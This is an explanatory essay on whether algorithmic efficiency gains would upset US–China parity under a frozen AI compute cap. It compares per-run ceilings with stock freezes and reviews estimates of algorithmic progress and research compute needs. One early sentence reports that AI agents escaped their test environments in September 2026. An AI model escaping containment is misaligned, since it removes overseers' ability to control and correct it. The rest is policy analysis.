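# Does algorithmic progress upset parity under a frozen cap on AI compute?

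## What a compute cap freezes and what it leaves free

Compute is the calculation used to build and run AI systems, and the term also covers the hardware that performs it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a large model takes a vast number of these operations to adjust billions of internal numbers, using thousands of specialised chips running in parallel for weeks or months. The finished model needs chips again every time somebody uses it.

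AI developers have made their models more capable partly by using more compute, so several proposals for slowing AI would limit compute. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined calls for a slower pace (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). No compute cap binds the United States and China. Their presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, and the US Treasury Secretary said the competition for AI supremacy would go on, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

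If the two governments froze their hardware, researchers on both sides would still look for ways to get more out of the same chips, and some would find them. The balance the freeze was meant to hold might then shift without either side adding a chip.

### Why chips are easier to count than ideas

Analysts usually measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, where the H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia and other chips are converted according to their performance. The conversion matters for a cap because a state that had promised only to hold its number of chips constant could replace each one with a faster model.

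AI chips are conspicuous because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on these facts for verification. It presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards AI smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Because the supply chain is concentrated, inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. They would look for existing chips using power consumption, mandatory reporting, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Developers can also give a regulator an estimate of a training run's FLOP before it starts, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, whereas nobody knows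 how capable a model is until it exists.

A new training method has no serial number and draws no power until someone uses it. It may fit on a page of notes, and a researcher can remember it and take it to another employer. The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as hardware, but its inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and intelligence work to check compliance with the research restrictions.

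Counting chips therefore misses part of what a state can do with them. Analysts capture the missing part with the idea of effective compute:

E = A × C

C is physical compute, which a hardware freeze holds constant. A is the efficiency of the algorithms, data and training methods, set to 1 in a starting year. It can keep growing under the freeze, and this growth is algorithmic progress. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, A rises from 1 to 3, and a laboratory with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 30,000. MIRI, citing a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, estimates that A grows about threefold a year, and probably faster recently.

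### The per-run ceiling and the stock freeze

People who argue about "capping compute" often mean different caps, and the effect of better algorithms depends heavily on which one a treaty adopts.

A per-run ceiling limits the compute used in any single training run, and the limit is the same for everybody. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Extra training of a finished model would face a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP. To prevent secret runs, the draft also bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI thinks inspectors might notice such a run, though it concedes that they probably could not reliably monitor clusters that small. A data centre with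 100,000 of these chips would pass the ceiling in under three hours. The ceiling is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can already download.

To see what better algorithms do here, take the ratio of two sides' effective compute:

E₁/E₂ = (A₁/A₂) × (C₁/C₂)

When both sides train at the ceiling, C₁ equals C₂, so the formula reduces to A₁/A₂. If one side's methods are three times as efficient, its best permitted run has three times the effective compute of its rival's, and the rival cannot close the gap by adding chips.

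A cap that applies only to individual training runs does not limit the number of runs, so a state with nine times as many chips could still train nine times as many models at the cap, or serve nine times as many users. Under the MIRI draft, the side with the better models on signing day would also keep that advantage for a while, because people could keep using models from before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP.

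A stock freeze holds each side's total stock of AI chips at an agreed level. The levels need not be equal, and a treaty that froze current stocks would preserve any existing inequality. If the stocks stand at 9 to 1, the formula gives a ratio of 9 × A₁/A₂. As long as both sides use equally good methods, the ratio stays at 9, however good those methods become. To draw level, the smaller side would need methods nine times as efficient as its rival's, which is two years of progress at threefold a year. If the larger side has the better methods, the ratio rises above 9.

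A stock freeze doesn't limit how a government uses its chips, so it could put most of them into a single training run. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that this concentration matters more than national totals, and that China had access to enough chips to match the leading American runs of the time, which used roughly 100,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* similarly argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more easily than they affect any individual run. So under a stock freeze at 9 to 1, the largest runs on each side could still be close to equal in size, at least for a time. CSIS doubts that China could keep this up indefinitely, since on current trends one frontier model in 2030 would take millions of chips.

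Other designs combine features of both. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario, Plan A, in which nations trade compute allowances under a common limit and so hold economic growth to one doubling a year. The plan caps total compute but lets the total rise. Parrack's proposal for a slowdown would cap the compute that laboratories use for research and development but let them keep deploying their existing models.

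### The present balance

Estimates suggest that a freeze now would leave the United States with roughly six to ten times as much AI compute as China. Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, put the ratio at about 9 to 1 in October 2026. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, a little over 6 to 1, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at 10 to 1.

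The gap looks wider between the leading laboratories. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. The estimate includes compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same number as a ratio between the two countries, so a quoted "16 to 1" may compare either laboratories or countries.

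Parrack estimates a much smaller ratio, about 3.5 to 1, between one leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart. This is consistent with his national ratio of 9 if American chips are spread over more large developers than Chinese chips are. It is harder to reconcile with the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16, though the Institute may be adding up several laboratories on each side. Since these two estimates of roughly the same thing differ by a factor of more than four, neither is likely to be accurate to the nearest whole number.

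Part of the disagreement is over which chips count as Chinese. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these legally, obtain others through smugglers, and rent the largest share in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Under a stock freeze, negotiators would have to decide whether that cluster counts toward China's allowance, Norway's or America's. They could avoid the question with a per-run ceiling, which would apply to a run wherever it took place.

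Smuggled chips are even harder to place. In April 2026 the research institute Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, put the compute smuggled into China at between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The ratio between the two countries' compute is also changing. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule against overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. If the rule works, it will cut the rented share. 80,000 Hours puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. The date of a freeze would therefore affect the ratio it locked in, and both governments would know this as they negotiated the date.

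### Why a later shift can undo a bargain made today

A state that is content with today's balance of power still has reason to worry about tomorrow's. The political scientist James Fearon gave the classic account in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War destroys things of value, so there is normally some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fight anyway if nobody can enforce the division later, which is known as the commitment problem. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war now and would lose the equivalent of 10 a year by fighting it. Fighting is then worth 40 a year to each, so both prefer an even split. But if both expect the second state's chance of winning to rise to 80% next year, fighting will then be worth 70 to it, and it will leave the first state at most 30. The second state can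 promise today to keep taking only half, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger, so the first state does better to fight now for 40. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause many such breakdowns. When the shift is small or slow, the rising state can usually compensate the other as it happens.

A compute cap is a bargain with the same weakness, because neither side can credibly promise to leave a better algorithm unused. If algorithms can shift the balance far under the cap, the state that expects to lose ground has a reason to refuse the deal, or to cheat or break out while it is still strong. If the possible shift is small, the cap may hold even though A keeps rising.

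Stability alone would not make a cap acceptable. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place. A freeze on compute stocks at a 9 to 1 American advantage could fail for that reason. An equal per-run ceiling removes the objection for single runs, but Washington would have to accept losing part of its hardware advantage.

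### The case for widening and the case for erosion

Parity in what follows means the balance that the agreement fixed, whether that is equality in each run or a ratio such as 9 to 1 between stocks. The argument that algorithms would upset it, which can go by the name of the widening argument, needs three premises:

1. Algorithmic gains are large, and they continue after the cap takes effect.
2. The gains fall unevenly, so that one side gets them earlier or gets more out of them.
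3. The advantage lasts long enough to be worth something, or it compounds.

If all three premises hold, one side pulls ahead and upsets the agreed balance, even though both keep to the cap. The first premise is uncertain because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and a cap may slow the testing. The second doesn't specify which side gains. ChinaTalk expects the advantage to lean towards American laboratories, which can run more experiments, but grants that Chinese ones have produced remarkable innovations in efficiency. The third premise matters most, because a lead that vanishes in weeks would worry almost no one, while a lead that helps its owner find the next improvement sooner could grow from a small start.

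The opposing argument concedes that algorithms improve quickly and denies that this changes the balance for long:

1. Ideas cross borders, after a short diffusion lag.
2. The rival can use them, with the chips, engineers and data it has.
3. An idea that both sides use multiplies both stocks by the same factor.

These imply that an algorithmic lead erodes and the ratio of effective compute falls back to the ratio of hardware. That ratio is 1 between runs at a common ceiling. Between frozen stocks it is 9, or whatever other ratio the treaty sets, so unequal stocks remain unequal after the lead erodes.

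Some evidence supports the first premise. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip between researchers, moves from one laboratory to another, and reconstruction from public information among the channels. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on Epoch AI's capabilities index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

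But those months come from a world without a cap, in which Chinese laboratories could query American models and train on the answers. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China develops at home from what it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, copied outputs, espionage and returning researchers. A treaty could increase or reduce what China derives, because governments that could no longer add chips would have more reason to guard their own algorithms and to steal each other's.

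The two arguments are also partly compatible. Each new advance might give one side a lead that it loses some months later, so that the balance holds on average but is upset much of the time. Whether a cap could survive that would depend on how much a state could do with its lead before the other side caught up.

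## How much better algorithms add to a fixed stock of compute

The widening argument holds only if algorithmic gains are large. Let g be the factor by which algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute each year. At g = 3, a frozen stock of chips provides nine times as much effective compute after two years. At g = 1.1, it provides only a tenth more after one year, and a cap signed today would have much the same effect for a long time. Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the published estimates of g in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and their error bars ran from about 1.1 to 300.

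### How researchers measure g

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition by rebuilding 15 popular open-source models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Effective compute had therefore doubled every 16 months, which gives a g of about 1.7.

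Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the estimated contribution of better algorithms depends on the performance level chosen for the comparison. An early model could have reached an easy level with a bit more compute, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. It might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

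Other researchers avoid the choice by fitting one equation to many models at once. The equation predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and release date. Any improvement that comes with a later release date, after allowing for size and data, counts as algorithmic progress. The method needs a lot of data, and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) adds that it assumes a particular mathematical form that is unlikely to be exactly right.

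### Estimates from three to sixty times a year

The threefold figure that people usually quote comes from an equation of this kind. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured their loss, which is the error a model makes in predicting the next piece of a text. Their starting point was a known regularity:

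loss ≈ a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let N and D count for more each year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more data than they really were. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying the two yearly gains gives the gain in effective compute. They found that these gains doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 6.3. The published version gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a g between about 1.5 and 64.

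This work covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which turns the model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length before answering. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain that large.

Loss on old texts is a dated yardstick, but newer tests wear out within a year or two, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

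capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they compared models within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of openly published models, because models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same rise from compute alone would have had to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

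The estimate of 6 is based on twelve Llama models. Using only the second generation gives 4, using only the third gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Other calculations in the same paper, which estimate k differently or not at all, give central values between about 3 and 20.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies a simple method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, it finds the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them and fits a trend line to their compute over time. The median trend is a 16-fold drop in compute per year, while an average weighted toward scores with better data gives a drop of about 60-fold. Individual trends range from twofold to 30,000-fold, and MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

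A trend line drawn from a single pair of models can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives an implausible fivefold gain each month, or 244-million-fold in a year. The gap was that large because xAI had used a lot of compute to train Grok 4.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that extravagant models of this sort accounted for the whole result. When MIRI's researcher removed the two models the commenter had named, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. For the year to September 2026, the researcher expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about 20-fold and the commenter expected about 13-fold, a fairly small difference given the intervals involved.

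In February 2026, Ho's best guess was a factor of 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. He warned that his number might change from day to day. He argues for "several times a year" because different methods all point to fast progress, but the methods overlap more than this suggests. He is the first author of two of the papers above, and MIRI's analysis uses Epoch AI's figures for training compute. If those figures are wrong, several of the estimates are wrong too.

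A frozen stock of compute has to run models as well as train them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance had been falling five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the threefold figure close to the pre-training rate.

### Catching up with a capability and going beyond it

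MIRI specifies that its figure of 16 to 60 describes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to do something somebody has already done. Frontier progress is the gain in what the best methods can achieve with a given amount of compute, including things no model has done before.

Catching up should normally be faster than getting there first. A developer who knows that something is possible is more willing to spend money on it, and may learn roughly how others did it. The developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of BERT, the model it copied, using 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

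*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold over the period it studied. But at the frontier, training compute grew by nearly 5,000-fold, and the algorithmic gains that all developers shared added only a factor of 7.5.

For the state that is behind, the catch-up rate matters most, because it determines when its chips will be enough to match what its rival can already do. Suppose the leader has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and the laggard can use only 10^25. The laggard can match that model in about nine months if the catch-up rate is 20-fold a year, or in just over two years if it is 3-fold.

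The leader depends on frontier progress, which in recent years has come partly from training each model with far more compute than the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Under a freeze, the leader could enlarge its training runs only by taking chips from other uses, so most further progress would have to come from better methods. Ho and Denain estimate that algorithms alone would have improved the most capable models by about 0.3 units a year on their scale at fixed compute, compared with the actual 0.55. By this rough measure, a leader with frozen chips might keep a little over half its former pace if its researchers kept finding improvements as fast as before.

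Distillation helps the leader much less. Ho notes that a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but not to exceed them. MIRI's figure of 60 therefore doesn't imply that the best models under a cap would improve as though their developers had 60 times the chips each year.

### Three reasons to doubt the numbers

The most damaging objection is that the 2024 equation treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains how this can bias the results. If a laboratory with better algorithms trains on modest amounts of data because it can outperform its competitors without more, its models do well on little data, and the fitted equation understates how much data matters. The equation then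 attributes some of the improvement from larger datasets to the passage of time, so its estimate of g is too high.

There is some sign that the 2024 paper's estimate of β, the exponent on data, is too low. It is about 0.04, while experiments that keep the algorithms fixed give about 0.37. The rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too fast. Correcting this would divide the exponential growth rate by nine, so a g of 3 would become the ninth root of 3, or about 1.13.

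Whitfill calls the number a first-pass estimate, and his summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes it as "weak evidence". The equation can also understate progress, if the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the most data. In his simulations, the equation estimated true progress of 45% a year as either 16.5% or 93%, depending on which pattern he assumed. Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the size of the models in their data, but Ho later wrote that Whitfill's criticism was potentially devastating.

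A g near 1.1 is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons, though. Alibaba released two Qwen models seven and a half months apart, and the later one outscored the earlier one with about a tenth of the training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test with about the same training compute, a gain Ho estimates at two- to fivefold a year. Distillation may account for part of both gains, so they are better evidence about catch-up than about the frontier.

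Post-training also distorts the estimates, in both directions. The 2024 figure omits its benefits, which can be large. One of the studies listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that, at least on some tests, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Later estimates include some of the benefit but mostly count only pre-training compute, so recent models seem to have needed less compute than they did. MIRI believes the omitted compute is small, under 10% for most of the models it used.

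Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. In the Qwen comparison, the newer, smaller model took more compute to run because it wrote much more for each answer. A per-run ceiling doesn't limit that extra compute, but under a stock freeze it has to come from the same chips, so part of the measured gain would disappear.

The last doubt is about what kind of progress the numbers measure. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year it would be roughly a million times as efficient. Yet the two models' algorithms look fairly similar. Ho attributes much of the difference to better training data, including text written by other models, and part of the rest to a few innovations that help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old and new designs side by side for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and trace most of the gains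 they measured to such scale-dependent innovations.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, is more sceptical still. It guesses that core algorithms, excluding the Transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, it uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The post attributes this 600-fold saving to factors of roughly 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a g of 1.9, with better data the largest factor.

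Whether a gain comes from algorithms or data affects which states can get it. A state can learn a new training method from a published paper, but to get good data it has to pay experts or use a stronger model, which it may not be allowed to do.

### What a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is worth later

The table below shows how the effect of the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would change if algorithms kept improving by a factor of 3 or 10 a year despite the cap. The middle columns give the FLOP that signing-day methods would need to match a run at the ceiling. The right-hand columns give the FLOP a developer would need, with the improved methods, to match the best run allowed on signing day.

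| Years after signing | Worth of a run at the ceiling, g = 3 | Worth of a run at the ceiling, g = 10 | FLOP to match the signing-day run, g = 3 | FLOP to match the signing-day run, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 |

The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. The largest legal run would be worth that much after two years at g = 10, and after a little more than four at g = 3. Developers might progress at the faster catch-up rate until they matched the models that existed when the treaty was signed, provided the treaty let them train on those models' outputs. After that, they would progress only at the slower frontier rate. If Whitfill's correction were fully right, the largest legal run would be worth only 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP after three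 years.

DeepSeek used about four times the treaty's compute ceiling to train R1, which it released in January 2025. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer in October 2026 could match R1 with only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, an amount the treaty allows.

The right-hand columns matter more to inspectors. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites rates from 3 to 60 a year, argues that regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold they set, and that dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. At first, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would need 730 days to match the best signing-day run. After three years, they would need 27 days at g = 3 and under 18 hours at g = 10.

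Negotiators could write a falling threshold into the treaty, but they would first have to agree on g. If they cut the threshold by a factor of three each year and g was actually 10, a legal training run after three years would have 37 times the effective compute they meant to allow.

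## Whether algorithms keep improving once compute is frozen

A threshold that falls by a fixed factor each year makes sense only if g stays roughly constant. Yet every estimate of g comes from years in which developers were adding compute quickly. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was on course for about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. For 2026 it committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds, roughly triple the 2025 budget according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. No leading laboratory has had to work with a frozen stock of compute, so the effect of a freeze can only be inferred.

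GPT-5 is the closest thing to a test of frozen compute. Its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and Ho noted in early 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. But OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled in the meantime. Progress can evidently continue for a while when final training runs stop growing, but GPT-5 provides little evidence about what happens when compute for experiments stops growing too.

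### Why research needs compute

Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change to a model's design will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. Testing on small models takes less compute, but the results can mislead. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Other ideas fail at small scale but work at large scale. For example, teaching a model to reason at length would probably not have helped a model as small as GPT-2.

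These experiments use far more compute than the training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest of the spending paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

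Under a stock freeze, a laboratory could give its experiments more compute by taking chips from other work, but only for a short time. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on running models for users at $1.8 billion. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers and training final models and spent all the money on experiments, its experiments would have had about 1.5 times as much compute. The following year, its research budget grew to about 1.8 times its size, so even this reallocation would have replaced less than one year of ordinary growth.

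Under a per-run ceiling, laboratories could run more experiments as they bought more chips. They could not check how a method behaves above the ceiling, but they would have little use for that knowledge under the treaty.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, asked in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* how much algorithmic progress would still have happened if compute had been capped all along. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail. He left out methods the developers did not use, even if they were widely cited.

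For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could confirm that the result was unchanged without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

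Barnett then applied two hypothetical caps. One limited the total compute for developing an innovation to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The other limited researchers to the speed of eight H100s. Each cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival states.

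The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run is much looser than either cap. The most compute-intensive innovation in the catalogue took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP over all its experiments, so all of the innovations would have fit under that ceiling. The draft's approval rules and limits on research would still delay some of the work.

Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, however, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the increase. All eight innovations from 2024 used more compute than the GPT-2 cap would have allowed, and seven used at least 30 times as much. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett accepts that caps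 at those levels may slow progress.

His method could err either way. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and everything closed laboratories keep secret, so researchers used more compute than he counted. But they also had plenty of it and little reason to use it sparingly. Under a cap, they could run smaller tests, abandon bad ideas sooner, or keep their chips running for longer.

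The count also gives every innovation equal weight. The Transformer, probably the most important of the 36, would have fit easily under either cap. The 2022 Chinchilla study, which worked out how to balance a model's size against its training data, took about 10^23 FLOP and would have far exceeded the GPT-2 cap.

### Progress that came from growing compute

If much of the measured progress was a by-product of growing compute, a freeze would slow it even if researchers kept finding new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues make this case in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, appears to widen as training runs grow. If a developer trained the same Transformer design every year, increasing only the compute, its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against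 an earlier Transformer. That apparent improvement would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

They estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, while compute budgets grew 4.1-fold a year. They attribute 88% of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and to the rebalancing of model size and training data that followed Chinchilla. Everything else they examined raised efficiency 2.6-fold over the whole period, or about 9% a year. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, and better data may account for part of the shortfall. Even if the whole shortfall came from progress that doesn't depend on scale, improvements other than Transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing would have raised efficiency by only about 30% a year.

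This would be a low forecast for a freeze, because it assumes that nobody finds another design as good as the Transformer. A laboratory with a large frozen stock of compute could apply such a design at full scale and gain a great deal at once. Such designs are hard to recognise, because a method that helps only in large runs may look mediocre in small ones. The estimates also extrapolate far beyond the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained.

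Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, came to a similar view using a scaled-down GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale together helped as much as using about 3.5 times the compute, while the Transformer has helped as much as using 10 to 50 times the compute at large scale. He expects hardware limits to slow progress without halting it, and cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on export-restricted H800s, compared with 30.8 million on faster H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But DeepSeek's most useful methods also work best at large scale, and it could draw on the discoveries of competitors whose compute was growing.

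Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, adds that each increase in hardware may have made easy discoveries possible at a scale nobody had explored. A fixed stock of hardware would end that source of discoveries.

### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

A government that couldn't add chips might hire more researchers. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a laboratory minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. When σ is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra chips add nothing. Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

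Suppose compute carries two-thirds of the weight in research and a laboratory doubles its staff without adding a chip. Its effective research effort rises by 26% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 1, by 30% if σ is 2.6, and not at all if σ is 0. So for staff increases that a state could achieve by hiring people, it matters a lot whether σ is close to zero but hardly matters whether it is 1 or 2.6. The difference between 1 and 2.6 would become important if AI systems supplied a hundred times as much labour.

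Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to pay. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

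They then measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, because an experiment at a fixed fraction of the best models' size needs more compute as those models grow. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments.

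Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the higher estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The lower estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks.

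A σ near zero is less alarming for research under a freeze than it sounds, because the scarce input in that version is the number of near-frontier experiments. When final training runs stop growing, the same chips can run the same number of these experiments each year. If a per-run ceiling made the largest runs smaller than they are today, the chips could run more of them.

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) doubts that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so developers have been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet progress hasn't slowed. Davidson adds that doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Josephson replies that the experiments researchers now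 call small, on dozens or hundreds of H100s, would have been enormous a few years ago. Under a freeze, these experiments would stop growing.

Later work has not settled the matter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assumed σ = 1 as a baseline and gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, because compute is roughly that share of research budgets. They suggested randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would test the effect of a cap much more directly. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements but leaves out the compute that experiments need.

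### Forecasts for a slowdown and a freeze

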